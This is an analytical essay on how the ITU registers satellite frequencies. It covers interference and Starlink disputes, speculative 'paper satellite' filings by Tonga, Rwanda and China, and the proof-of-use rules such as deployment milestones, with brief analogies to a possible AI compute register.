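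France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden reported multiple cases of satellite interference in mid-2024, which the operators Eutelsat and SES attributed to Russia, according to Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board*, a list of the trade outlet's articles on the Board. The complaints had reached the Board by its June meeting, for which ITU's *Minutes of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024) list an item on harmful interference with satellite broadcasts and a separate submission from Luxembourg. In January 2025 Space Intel Report still described the dispute as long-running, and as one of two in which ITU was reaching the limits of its power. The dispute had no item of its own at the Board's meeting in summer 2026, though this does not prove that the interference has ended.

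In a related complaint on the agenda, Lithuania reported continuing interference with satellite navigation receivers and with mobile telephone networks near the border with Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic. It also regularly detected false navigation signals, which can make a ship or aircraft calculate the wrong position. Russia had not replied to the reports. The Board urged Russia to prevent any transmission that might affect the receivers in Lithuania, asked the Bureau to support a meeting between the two sides, and had the new information published.

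Russia made a complaint of its own at the same meeting. It reported that since 1 January 2025 harmful interference had affected Yamal 402, a Russian satellite at 55° east whose frequencies are in the Master Register under three network names. The interference disrupted television and civil communications inside Russia. Russia argued from its own monitoring that the signals were being sent deliberately from Ukrainian territory. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules and told the Bureau to invite Ukraine to investigate if the interference continued. The Board was due to consider both complaints again at its meeting of 26 to 30 October 2026.

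Russia's complaint suggests that it still finds its own entries useful, whatever its conduct towards other states' satellites. However, the threat of cancellation does little to deter deliberate interference, because a jamming transmitter presumably has no entry for the Bureau to cancel. Under the rules Allison describes, the Board also cannot delete a state's other, properly used entries as a punishment.

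### Starlink terminals in Iran

The second dispute is about permission to transmit. Customers of Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, use small portable terminals that transmit to its satellites. Iran has not licensed the service, but people have smuggled terminals into the country. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations requires a licence from the government of the country where a station transmits. Resolution 22, adopted by a World Radiocommunication Conference, divides the work of stopping unlicensed terminals between the state that reports them and the state responsible for the satellites.

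Norway is the notifying administration for the satellite filings at issue, and the United States is listed on them as an associated administration. According to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, the two governments first replied that SpaceX had not authorised the use in Iran and that the users might be the Iranian government itself. The Board was not persuaded, and in October 2023 it asked both governments to take immediate action to disable the terminals.

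ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* records, meeting by meeting, the nearly three years of argument that followed. One disagreement was about who has to find the terminals. Norway and the United States objected that Iran had supplied no evidence of terminals it had detected, and Norway passed on SpaceX's view that checking where every terminal in the world was would be impracticable. Iran replied that it could not find them all because the terminals were too small and the country too large and mountainous. The Board agreed with Iran that a state need not locate every terminal before asking for help, because that would be impossible, but it noted more than once that Iran had not explained what efforts it had made.

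They also disagreed about what the operator must do. The Board accepted that SpaceX need not track terminals licensed in other countries or remove Iran from the satellites' coverage. But it argued that once a state has reported unauthorised transmissions, an operator that can locate and switch off the terminals must do so. It pointed out in November 2025 that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area. The Board conceded that Resolution 22 does not state this requirement and called it implied. Norway answered that it would not force SpaceX to comply without an explicit rule, and the United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

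The Board's reading fits the purpose of the resolution, since the operator may be the only party able to find the terminals. But the Board's concession about the wording gave Norway a legal argument, and only a conference of states can settle the point by changing the text.

The conflict intensified after protests in Iran. In January 2026, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), the Iranian ambassador in Geneva wrote to ITU to demand immediate steps, claiming that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage. The Board does not rule on such claims or on what users do with their connection. In the summer it also declined to consider an Iranian submission about the content of broadcasts by the satellite channel Iran International, because content is outside its mandate.

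In March 2026 the Board found that Norway's actions did not comply with the rules, and strongly urged Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled. It also concluded that it has no authority to suspend a satellite system's frequency assignments on the ground that the responsible state disregards Resolution 22. Iran asked for suspension again, and neither government sent a reply to the meeting in June and July. The Board repeated its conclusions and decided to report the difficulties to the 2027 conference.

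At the same meeting, the Board ordered the removal of another satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the Master Register. The Bureau had asked China for proof that the network was still in operation and had received no answer after two reminders. A state can therefore lose an entry because it fails to show that it is using it, while Norway kept its entries after the Board had found it in breach of the rules. Publicity was the strongest measure the Board had against Norway. It seems to have had some effect, since both governments objected to a web page about the case, but it did not change their conduct.

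The Starlink case has a fairly close counterpart in AI, although ITU does not draw the comparison. A developer can offer a model over the internet in a country whose government has banned the model, and it can usually block most users there by their network addresses. That government could use an entry in an AI register to find out which state to complain to. Judging by the Starlink case, the complaint would achieve little if the responsible state sympathised with the users or did not want to restrain its own company.

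### The UN register of space objects

Satellites also appear in a second international register, which the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs keeps under the Registration Convention of 1975. It serves to identify the state responsible for each object in space, so if debris damages a satellite, the register can help the injured state find out whom to approach. Registration gives no right to a position in orbit and no protection against interference or collision.

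The two registers can also list different states for the same satellite, because the Master Register records the administration that filed for its frequencies and the UN register records the launching state. Norway is answerable at ITU for the Starlink filings in the Iranian dispute, although SpaceX is an American company that launches from the United States.

Allison finds the UN register weak on several points. More than one country can meet the definition of launching state, for instance when a company in one country buys a launch from a site in another, and it may be unclear which country has to register the object. The convention sets no specific time limit for registering an object or updating its entry. It has no standard list of data, nobody verifies what states submit, and a state that fails to register anything faces no consequences. States have never revised the convention, though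 they have revised the Radio Regulations.

Part of the difference may come from what each register offers. A government that fails to notify the ITU of a satellite puts its operator's frequencies at risk, so the operator has a strong reason to press for the filing. Nobody suffers a comparable loss if a government registers an object late with the UN. Allison does not make this argument, and the UN register's record does not fully support it. More than seventy states are parties to the convention, and Allison reports that even some states outside it follow its provisions. A register can evidently attract entries without giving anything in return, at least for objects that other countries can observe with radar and telescopes.

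Both registers have trouble with military satellites, very small satellites, and satellites that pass to another state while in orbit. Transfers would be a worse problem for AI models. Only one operator can control a satellite at a time, but a developer that sells a copy of a model's weights keeps the original, and the buyer may be in a country that never declared the model.

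## Why states file for satellites they may never launch

An earlier filing obliges later filers to negotiate, so a state has reason to file long before it has a satellite, and sometimes without meaning to build one. A network that exists only as a filing is called a paper satellite. *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur* (Leive, 1996), written for an ITU committee on satellite procedures, uses the term for networks that will never come into use, whether they are still in coordination or already in the Master Register.

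Nobody can apply that definition with certainty on the day of filing, and Leive remarks that in a sense every system starts out as a paper satellite. Many paper satellites are projects that failed because investors withdrew, governments changed their minds or engineers ran into trouble. A filing is speculative when the state has no firm plan for the network, or asks for far more than it plans to build. Outsiders usually have to guess this from the operator's funding, factories and launch contracts.

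### What a filing costs and what it brings

Leive traced over-filing to the rules of his day, which gave rights to whoever filed first, except under the frequency plans. Filing was free apart from the work of preparing the papers, and a state that never launched faced no penalty, so the system offered "all benefits and virtually no costs or risks".

The 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference introduced a filing fee. ITU's *Paper Tigers* (2002) puts it at roughly 5,000 to 21,000 Swiss francs, depending on the type of system, the number of frequency bands and the difficulty of coordination, and calls this a tiny fraction of the cost of developing, building and launching a satellite. Paying the fee lets the filer hold its place for years while it looks for investors and customers, or sell the use of that place to an operator that filed too late to get one.

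Leive distinguished several motives, only some of them disreputable. A state may file to keep rivals away from a position, or to transfer the rights to someone else. It may describe a satellite with more power and wider coverage than it needs, because nobody can predict the markets that a satellite now under construction will serve in fifteen years. It may also file for more positions than it needs because it expects to lose some in coordination; Leive mentions filings for ten positions by states that would launch one or two satellites. Some entries also remain in the Master Register after the satellites they describe have stopped operating, because nobody has removed them.

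Each state's filings also give other states a reason to file, since a state that waits will have more networks ahead of it. According to ITU, many of the larger satellite-operating countries opposed filing fees as a burden on a costly industry, and a handful of developing countries joined them, arguing that fees violated the principle of fair and free access to orbit.

The same temptation could arise in AI if governments capped the world's total training compute and allocated it in the order that states declared their training runs. A state would then have reason to declare enormous runs for which it had no chips. This is an extrapolation from radio, and the ITU does not discuss it.

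### Tonga's positions in the geostationary orbit

The best-known speculative filings came from Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) is the fullest account. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then dominated international satellite links. Nilson had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming orbital positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region, and in 1987 he began to lobby the king of Tonga to claim them. In 1989 a company usually called Tongasat became the kingdom's exclusive agent for satellite matters, with the king's daughter as its largest shareholder.

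On 23 March 1990 Tonga filed for sixteen orbital positions. If satellites on the same frequencies have to stay two degrees apart, the ring has room for 180, so Tonga was claiming almost 9 per cent of it. Nilson hoped to lease each position for about US$2 million a year. *The International Telecommunication Union* (Lyall, 1994) instead reports 31 positions in 1992. Van Fossen's account is more convincing because it dates the filing to the day and has the dispute settled by June 1991. In both accounts, Tonga kept six positions.

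Five member countries of Intelsat complained to the International Frequency Registration Board, the Bureau's predecessor, that Tonga wanted to warehouse positions until it could lease them for speculative profit. Intelsat itself petitioned the ITU in August 1990 to change the rules, and two American satellite companies asked their own regulator to act against Tonga's plans. The objectors also had commercial reasons, since cheap satellites at Tonga's positions would compete with theirs. In June 1991 Tonga agreed with the registration board to give up ten positions and keep six until 1999. It soon added three more, which made it the world's sixth-largest claimant, after the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

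Tongasat then looked for tenants. Unicom, an American company, agreed in November 1991 to lease two positions but never put a satellite in either. Rimsat, an Indiana company, leased two positions for ten years. It agreed to pay US$1.2 million in advance, US$1.5 million for each satellite and US$100,000 a month, split equally between the Tongan government and Tongasat. The advance alone came to US$600,000 per position, which would have covered the highest ITU fee of 2002 on at least 28 filings, since a Swiss franc was then worth less than a dollar. A speculator could therefore have leased only one position out of 28 and still recovered its fees.

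Rimsat filled the positions with inexpensive Russian satellites. A transponder on these satellites, the unit that receives a signal and sends it back down, cost as little as US$700,000 a year, less than half the normal price. So the filings did bring satellites into use, probably sooner than an operator from a richer country would have.

Other states tested Tonga's claim. In 1992, according to van Fossen, Indonesia moved an old satellite to 134° East, one of Tonga's positions (Lyall dates the move to January 1993). Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian links, and the two governments agreed in late 1993 to share the position, though the quarrel soon resumed. In July 1994 a Chinese rocket launched Apstar 1, a satellite belonging to a Hong Kong company, towards 131° East, one degree from satellites registered by Tonga and Japan. According to Lyall, neither China nor Hong Kong had taken the matter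 through the ITU's procedures. After protests, the satellite went instead to 138° East, another of Tonga's positions, and Tonga began to collect fees from the owners. Tonga obtained these payments from operators backed by a much larger state largely because of its filings.

The business earned much less than Nilson had promised. Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995, and its Russian suppliers took the satellites back. Tongasat paid US$636,494 into the kingdom's trust fund for 1994 and US$492,106 for 1995, less than 5 per cent of his early projections. By 1998 it was collecting fees for satellites at only two of the nine positions. In 2003 Tongasat bought an old satellite and moved it to 70° East. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that doubters could see the satellite as a placeholder to stop ITU from taking the position away.

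Lyall doubted that Tonga had acted in the good faith that the law of treaties requires, because the drafters of the rules had not expected a state to claim positions in order to rent them out. He also gave the counterargument that a less developed country was gaining some benefit from space. Tonga argued that it had done nothing illegal. The registration board seems to have had no rule that let it refuse the filings outright, since it asked Tonga to justify them and then persuaded it to reduce them.

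### Rwanda's constellation

A constellation is a group of satellites that work together, usually in low orbits where each one passes quickly over the ground and another has to take its place. One filing can cover the whole group, so a state can file for thousands of satellites at once. The ITU received Rwanda's filing for a constellation called Cinnamon-937 on 21 September 2021, according to Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021), which quotes the note sent with it.

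The note gives a total of 327,320 satellites, which most news reports repeated, but the figure is almost certainly a mistake. The satellites would orbit in 27 shells, each made up of orbits with the same tilt to the equator. Every shell has 12,960 satellites except the one above the equator, which is a single plane, so the other 26 shells alone hold 336,960. If the equatorial plane holds 360 satellites, the total is 337,320. That equals 937 planes of 360 satellites each, which would also explain the name.

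Rwanda had tried before. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) reports an unsuccessful filing on 20 August in the name of a company called Marvel Space Communications. In a statement on the new filing, quoted in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, the national space agency said that filings were essential to "secure the possibility of future satellite launches". The heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies told Space Intel Report that they were as surprised as everyone else. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a catalogue of satellites, guessed that Rwanda wanted to establish that Americans would not own all of low orbit.

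*Wyler behind Rwanda's 300,000 satellite plan* (Forrester, 2021) relayed a newspaper report that Greg Wyler, an American entrepreneur who had founded earlier satellite ventures, was behind the scheme. In June 2022 an official of the space agency still insisted that Rwanda wanted to go ahead with Wyler's company E-Space (Forrester, 2022, *Rwanda still wants 300,000+ satellites*). A year later the French government filed for a constellation of 116,640 satellites for E-Space, and the trade press described the Rwandan plan as scaled back. Hill's January 2026 column, *No more room in space?*, notes that none of the Cinnamon-937 satellites has reached orbit and that Rwanda cannot launch any itself.

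The filing still brought Rwanda some attention. The agency's chief strategy officer told Space Intel Report that the filing proved the country's regulatory work was "competitive on the global scale".

### A million satellites on file

*One million (paper) satellites*, a count that Falle, Wright and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, made it clearer how typical Rwanda was. They used ITU's "as received" database, which holds filings as administrations send them. They extracted every constellation of ten or more satellites filed between 1 January 2017 and 31 December 2022, and tried to leave out repeated filings for the same satellites.

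The filings covered more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, an estimated 115-plus times the number then operating in orbit. More than 90 of the constellations had over 1,000 satellites each, 23 had over 5,000 and eight had over 10,000. China had filed about 65 constellations and the United States about 45, but Germany, Spain, Norway, France and Solomon Islands had also filed for more than 10,000 satellites.

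The total depends heavily on a few filings. Rwanda's filing for Cinnamon-937 supplies about a third of it, and without that filing the total would be roughly 700,000 satellites instead of a million. The count also doesn't distinguish speculative filings from others. Falle and colleagues consider it likely that many of the satellites will never fly. They suggest that some filers may want to impress investors or sell the rights, and that others may be keeping spectrum for later, but they don't attribute these motives to particular filers.

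Falle and colleagues report that SpaceX had filings through Norway, Germany and the United States, and that OneWeb, another satellite internet company, had filings through Britain, France and Mexico. Solomon Islands filed for an Australian company, and Papua New Guinea for an American one. States differ in the fees they charge and in how closely they examine applicants, so a company can look for the least demanding state, as shipowners do when they register vessels under a flag of convenience. Van Fossen made the same comparison for Tonga in 1999. Falle and colleagues do not accuse the smaller states of bad faith, since a filing also offers them a way into a high-technology industry.

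Tonga returned to the business in October 2023, when SpaceX used it to file for 29,988 satellites (de Selding, 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*). Hill thinks SpaceX may never need all the satellites it has filed for. But SpaceX launched about 2,300 satellites in 2025 alone, so the size of a filing alone doesn't show that the satellites won't be launched.

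### The Chinese filings of December 2025

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in roughly 14 constellations, the most it had ever submitted, according to *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026). Two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, have 96,714 satellites each, and the other dozen total fewer than 10,000. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) identified the operator of CTC-1 and CTC-2 as the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, a new institute in Hebei province.

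The institute's members include universities and commercial companies, according to Hill, but it had no website in January. The Chinese authorities registered it on 30 December, one day after the filings for the two constellations went in. Behind the Black's *China proposes building two new satellite constellations, each with about 100,000 satellites* quotes a report that the documents named only a placeholder, "new operating agency", which may help to explain how the filings could come first. According to the same report, CTC-1 had both a general description for advance publication and a request for coordination, while CTC-2 had only the description.

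Critics took the size of the filings as evidence of hoarding. Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the scale alone rules out a near-term plan to deploy the satellites, and describes the filing system as a decisive contest for supremacy in space. China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful* compares the plan with China's launches and factory capacity. China put fewer than 200 satellites for such constellations into orbit in 2025. Even if the institute could buy the output of every Chinese satellite factory, including a planned one for 1,000 satellites a year, building the satellites would take at least a century.

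*Multiple satellite filings demonstrate transparency, responsibility and ambition* (2026), an editorial in the state-run *China Daily*, calls China's filings a "necessary, rules-based step". It argues that low orbits are finite and that latecomers face severe constraints once others have claimed them, so a country that wants a constellation has to file early, two to seven years before launch. It notes that other countries have filed for more than 100,000 satellites. It also says that filing gives no permanent ownership, because operators must meet deployment deadlines or risk losing their frequencies. It concludes from these deadlines and the growth of Chinese industry that the filings represent "commitment rather than speculation".

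The editorial is right about the rules, and Chinese companies do have real projects. Shanghai Spacesail Technologies plans about 15,000 satellites by 2030, and *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) reports that it had about 200 in orbit by June 2026. Forrester gives a higher total for China than the January reports did, and adds that American companies use the same tactic.

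But the need to file early does not explain why the filings include so many satellites. The editorial mentions factories that can each make 1,000 satellites a year. One such factory would need 193 years to build the two CTC constellations, and ten would need 19, not counting replacements for failed satellites. The CTC filings therefore look speculative at their declared size, although China may well build something much smaller under them. An operator that does not know how many satellites it will need has good reason to ask for the maximum, since adding to a filing later can bring a later priority date.

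China in Space reports that some Chinese writers suggested the filings were also meant to start an international debate about how the ITU distributes frequencies, now that Starlink dominates low orbit. Only days before, China's representative had complained about Starlink's use of spectrum and orbits at an informal United Nations meeting. A filing that exposes a weak rule may help to change it, but in the meantime it affects other operators just as a filing made to hoard would.

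### What paper satellites cost everyone else

The Bureau has to examine a paper satellite as carefully as a real one. In 1996, according to Leive, more than half of all filings needed correspondence before they were complete, and their quality was getting worse. In 2002 ITU reported a backlog of about 1,200 systems. It received 400 to 500 requests in a typical year, and about a tenth of them would lead to a launch. New requests had recently halved, which ITU attributed partly to the telecommunications slump. It is hard to say how much of the 14-month delay in 2026 came from speculative filings, because the Bureau was also short of staff.

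For an operator with a real satellite, coordination is the larger burden. Suppose that a new network could interfere with ten earlier ones, and that one of the ten will launch, as ITU's proportion suggests. The newcomer's government has to approach all ten administrations because it cannot tell which network will launch. The operator's engineers may have to lower the satellite's power or narrow its beam to protect nine networks that will never exist, which gives customers poorer service. An exaggerated filing makes this worse because the interference calculation uses the power and coverage listed in the filing.

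The problem extends to the Master Register, because paper satellites that complete the procedure appear in it "just as if they were real systems", in ITU's words. A planner who consults it therefore sees more satellites than are actually in orbit. Falle and colleagues were concerned with dangers other than radio interference. More satellites mean more collisions, more debris falling to earth and more streaks across astronomers' images, and governments cannot prepare in time if they do not know whether to expect 20,000 satellites or a million.

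Companies also divide one constellation among several filings, so a count of filings overstates the number of constellations. SpaceX submitted about 22 filings for its second generation of Starlink satellites. Satellites in low orbit must keep their combined signal below a limit that protects geostationary satellites. ITU has found that some operators split their filings because the whole constellation would exceed that limit in a single filing. ITU advises against the practice but had not prohibited it when Falle and colleagues wrote.

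The register can also miss satellites that exist. Leive mentions some that operated without any attempt at coordination, though he thought there were relatively few and could not establish how many.

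## Rules that demand proof of use

Any member state can file for a satellite that it may never launch, but it can keep the filing only if it meets certain conditions. Member states have added to these conditions, partly because filers kept finding easy ways to satisfy the existing ones.

### The seven-year limit

The oldest condition is a time limit for putting frequencies into use. Tonga's 1991 settlement gave it nine years from filing, and the limit under No. 11.44 is now seven years. The Bureau cancels frequencies that are not in use by then.

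A network can also lapse because of missing paperwork. Under the 2015 edition of Article 11, the Bureau cancels a published request if the state has not sent its first notice by the end of the seven years. The Bureau must warn the state at least six months before that date. If the network already has a provisional entry in the Master Register, the Bureau sends a reminder at least 15 days before the deadline and cancels the entry if no confirmation of use arrives within 30 days after it. In the earlier invented example, where the deadline is 1 March 2034, the reminder would go out by 14 February, and the state would lose the entry if the Bureau had not received confirmation by 31 March.

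The limit works without anyone having to prove bad faith. A filing that misses it lapses whether investors withdrew or the state never meant to build anything, and later filers no longer have to negotiate with its holder. Rwanda's filing for Cinnamon-937 should lapse on 21 September 2028 unless a suitable satellite is in orbit by then.

A state that misses the deadline can file again, but it then comes behind everyone who filed in the meantime. Losing its place is serious on a crowded part of the geostationary ring but makes no difference in a band where nobody else has filed since. The deadline could hardly be much shorter, because an operator with a real project needs several years to raise money, coordinate and build, and a paper satellite can hold its place for just as long.

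A filer without a new satellite can also meet the deadline with an old one, as Tonga may have done at 70° East in 2003.

### Contracts and fees

The 1997 conference tried to separate real projects from paper ones by asking about contracts. Under its Resolution 49, the administration must tell the Bureau who is building the satellite and who will launch it. The Bureau cancels a network if this information, known in the Radio Regulations as due diligence information, is still missing after seven years.

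A state can wait until late in the period to name the satellite's manufacturer and launcher, so a filing can keep its place for years without any contract. By then, an operator with a satellite in orbit can easily supply both names. The resolution therefore probably removes few filings that the time limit would not have removed anyway. It may be more useful for identifying the particular satellite, which makes it easier to notice when several networks rely on the same one. The Bureau still had a large backlog of filings in 2002, five years after the conference adopted the resolution.

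Filing fees followed in 1998. The ITU Council, a group of member states that governs the union between Plenipotentiary Conferences, sets the amounts in its Decision 482. The Bureau must send a reminder two months before payment is due. If the state does not pay, the Bureau cancels the publication and any resulting entry, and tells all administrations that they can disregard the entry. A resubmitted notice counts as new, so the state loses its original date, which may be the most valuable part of the filing.

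The threat is strong, but filing costs little. At the highest fee that the ITU reported in 2002, 21,000 Swiss francs, a filing for the 96,714 satellites of the Chinese network CTC-1 would have cost about 22 centimes per satellite. The Council has since amended its decision on fees, so this is not what China paid, but any fee that takes little account of the number of satellites will be low per satellite for a large network.

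In the *Weekly Wrap* column, Hill asks whether it is time for market-based fees. If the ITU charged 1,000 francs per satellite, CTC-1 would cost nearly 97 million francs, and its operator would have good reason to ask only for what it expected to build. However, developing countries objected to far smaller fees in the 1990s. A deposit refunded as satellites reached orbit would answer part of the objection, though a poor state would still have to find the money first.

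### Ninety days in position

Since the 2012 conference, No. 11.44B has required a geostationary satellite that can transmit or receive on the filed frequencies to remain at the notified position for 90 days without a break. The administration then has 30 days to report this, and the Bureau publishes the report on its website, where competitors can compare it with what they observe in orbit.

The date of bringing into use is the day the 90 days begin. In the invented example, the satellite could therefore arrive as late as 1 March 2034 and finish its stay at the end of May.

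The rule prevents an operator from securing a position with a satellite that only passes through or stops for a week. It also means that an old satellite used as a placeholder can preserve filings only in the bands it has equipment for. A satellite without equipment for the band from 19.7 to 20.2 GHz, for example, cannot preserve a filing in that band, however long it stays.

The satellite still does not have to belong to the filer or serve any customers. An operator with a spare satellite can leave it in place for three months and then move it, as long as the suspension rules allow the entry to stay in the register.

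### Suspensions and enquiries

Satellites fail, and operators sometimes need to move them, so No. 11.49 lets a state suspend the use of an entry. If the suspension lasts more than six months, the state must tell the Bureau. It must resume use within three years of the day use stopped, and a geostationary replacement has to complete another 90-day stay. Allison notes that the duty to report also covers partial suspensions.

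A state that reports late has less time. Suppose a satellite fails on 1 January 2030. If the state reports this by 1 July 2030, it has until 1 January 2033 to resume. If it reports on 1 January 2031, six months late, it has only until 1 July 2032. In general, a report that arrives *t* months after the failure, where *t* is more than 6, puts the deadline at

36 − (*t* − 6) = 42 − *t* months after the failure.

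The state then has 42 − 2*t* months left, which reaches zero when *t* is 21. This is presumably why the Bureau cancels the assignment if the report comes after more than 21 months. Before this rule, an operator could gain by not reporting a dead satellite, whereas now each month of delay shortens the time it has left by two months.

A single satellite could still keep the entries for several positions valid. If it spent 90 days at each of nine positions and 30 days on each move, a round would take 1,080 days and each position would be empty for 990 days at a time, which is less than three years. With a tenth position the gap would be 1,110 days, and the entries would lapse. This example is only arithmetic from the two rules, and the fuel needed for so many moves would shorten the satellite's life. Resolution 40, which the 2015 conference attached to the 90-day rule, also makes such a rotation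 visible because it requires the state to disclose that it recently used the same satellite elsewhere.

Enquiries under No. 13.6, like the one that led to China losing its entry for BLMIT-1, work best for geostationary satellites, because each has a fixed position where other operators can look for it. But the Bureau needs some reason for suspicion before it opens an enquiry.

### The 2019 rules for constellations

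Until 2019, according to Allison, the Regulations did not define what counted as bringing a non-geostationary satellite system into use. The 2015 conference had considered the matter too new to regulate. By 2019 filings for large constellations threatened to overwhelm the Bureau, and the member states had to decide how much of a constellation an operator must launch within seven years. Few operators could launch thousands of satellites in that time, but if they had to launch only one, they could use it to reserve room for thousands.

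The conference in Sharm el-Sheikh decided to require one satellite at first and more later. In an ITU seminar presentation, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, Zhang (2022) explains that one satellite in one orbital plane is enough to bring a communications or broadcasting constellation into use. An orbital plane is a group of satellites that follow each other along the same path. Resolution 35 then requires 10 per cent of the satellites to be in orbit within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 per cent within five years and all of them within seven.

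According to ITU, the administration has to send the Bureau deployment information about the satellites and their launches four times, once at the outset and once for each of these steps. The Bureau publishes this information. If a system misses a step, the Bureau reduces the system's assignments and records the reduction in the Master Register.

These steps apply only in the frequency bands and services listed in the resolution. Satellites that observe the earth, carry out scientific work or provide navigation do not have to follow them.

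### The timetable for CTC-1

SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* listed 3,660 orbital planes for CTC-1 and noted in January 2026 that the Bureau had not yet examined the filing. The third column below shows the deadlines that apply if the Bureau accepts the day of filing, 29 December 2025, as the date of receipt and if CTC-1 uses bands covered by Resolution 35.

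| Share of the network | Satellites in orbit | Deadline | Deadline if counted from the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 1 | 29 December 2032 | |
| 10 per cent | 9,671 | 29 December 2034 | 29 December 2027 |
| 50 per cent | 48,357 | 29 December 2037 | 29 December 2030 |
| 100 per cent | 96,714 | 29 December 2039 | 29 December 2032 |

The last column shows a common mistake. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* counts the two, five and seven years from the filing. Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026) correctly counts them from the end of the period for bringing the network into use. The periods are easy to confuse because an operator has seven years to launch one satellite and then seven more to launch the rest. If both periods began on the same day, the whole constellation would be due on the same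 date as its first satellite, making the one-satellite rule pointless. The Bureau also counts from the end of the first period. A French filing, AST-NG-NC-QV, reached its seven-year limit on 10 August 2023, and the Bureau's published table puts its steps on the same day in 2025, 2028 and 2030.

The condition about bands matters because press reports of CTC-1 do not give its frequencies. Its purpose is also unclear. According to China in Space, a Nanjing university that claims to be involved lists low-altitude object detection and safety supervision among its areas of cooperation with the new institute. If CTC-1 is a sensing network, or uses bands outside the resolution, a single satellite by the end of 2032 could be enough for the whole filing.

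If the steps do apply, China would have nine years to put 9,671 satellites into orbit. It would then have to add almost 12,900 a year until the end of 2037, more than five times what SpaceX launched in 2025, and about 24,200 a year in the two years after that, not counting replacements. At its full size, CTC-1 would almost certainly miss one of the later steps.

The operator would keep all the satellites it had launched if it missed a step. If it had 2,000 in orbit at the end of 2034, and the Bureau cut the entry to the largest network for which 2,000 satellites would meet the 10 per cent step, the entry would still cover 20,000. Without further launches, the same method would cut it to 4,000 after the 2037 step and 2,000 after the 2039 step. By then other operators would have planned around the full 96,714 satellites for nine years and around smaller but still inflated totals for another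 five. Hill similarly calculates that an operator could warehouse spectrum for 14 years.

### Results up to April 2025

The Bureau publishes a table of the constellations subject to Resolution 35. The version of 15 April 2025 has 29 entries. The table does not show how many filings lapse altogether, because a network appears in it only after its administration has sent a notice, and most paper satellites probably disappear before that.

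Ten of the entries each have one satellite in orbit, but together they cover 11,970 satellites. AST-NG-NC-QV accounts for 5,538 of them. The one-satellite rule evidently does little to discourage large filings.

The 10 per cent step is a harder test. By April 2025, 13 entries had reached this step, not counting four that were already complete. Seven met the requirement and five missed it. The Bureau had received data on the last, a Russian system, but gave no result. Norway's STEAM-1, with 442 of 4,408 satellites, and Britain's L5, with 279 of 2,692, passed narrowly, as did several others. The table probably shows how many satellites the administrations declared for the step, which may be fewer than they had in orbit.

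Some entries suggest that the Bureau does reduce filings. Britain's O3B-C missed the step, yet the table lists 4 satellites out of 40, exactly 10 per cent. Most likely the filing was once larger and was cut to 40. But the Canadian filing COMMSTELLATION also missed the step, with one satellite in orbit, and the table still lists it at 118 satellites more than two years after its deadline.

Liechtenstein's filings 3ECOM-1 and 3ECOM-3 seem to have received some relief. Each had one satellite out of 288 when the 10 per cent step fell due in 2023. The table records that both missed the step and notes that paragraph 12 of Resolution 35 applies, but it still lists each with its full 288 satellites. The filings probably belong to Rivada Space Networks, which plans a data network in low orbit, though the table does not name operators. Such relief may be fair to a company that has ordered its satellites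 and is waiting for a rocket. It also weakens the step for everyone else, because a filer that expects an exception has less reason to ask for a realistic number of satellites. The 50 per cent step required 144 satellites for each filing, by 10 June 2026 for 3ECOM-1 and 18 September 2026 for 3ECOM-3.

Operators can also use the same satellites for more than one filing. Three American entries named HIBLEO-2FL and HIBLEO-2FL2 each list 66 satellites as notified and 75 as deployed, and the 75 are almost certainly the same satellites in each entry. China's CTC-1 and CTC-2 filings may also describe one constellation in different bands, since both have the same number of satellites and planes. If so, China would need half as many satellites as the two filings appear to require.

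An AI register that favored early declarers would need similar rules, although the ITU does not make the comparison. Under the cap on training compute imagined earlier, for example, a declared run could lapse unless the developer started it by a certain date. Experience with constellations suggests that a start date alone would be a poor test. A developer could begin with a token amount of computation, much as an operator launches one satellite, so its share would have to shrink in proportion to the declared compute it had not used. Somebody would also have to measure the compute used, which is harder than checking whether a satellite is in orbit.

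### The 2023 changes and the 2027 conference

The Final Acts of the 2023 conference include a revised Resolution 35 and a new Resolution 8 on orbital tolerances. A filing gives the altitude and tilt of each orbit, but satellites drift and sometimes have to move to avoid each other. Without a tolerance, a rival could argue that a satellite a few kilometres off its filed altitude did not count towards a deployment step, or an operator could count a satellite in quite a different orbit from the one it had filed.

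The conference also worked on suspensions. In a working text that ITU (2023) circulated there, the duty to report applies when all the satellites of a system outside the geostationary orbit stop using a frequency. Read literally, this means that a constellation with one working satellite left would not count as suspended, which would benefit an operator whose other satellites had reached the end of their lives. The one-satellite rule has the same weakness at the start of a constellation's life.

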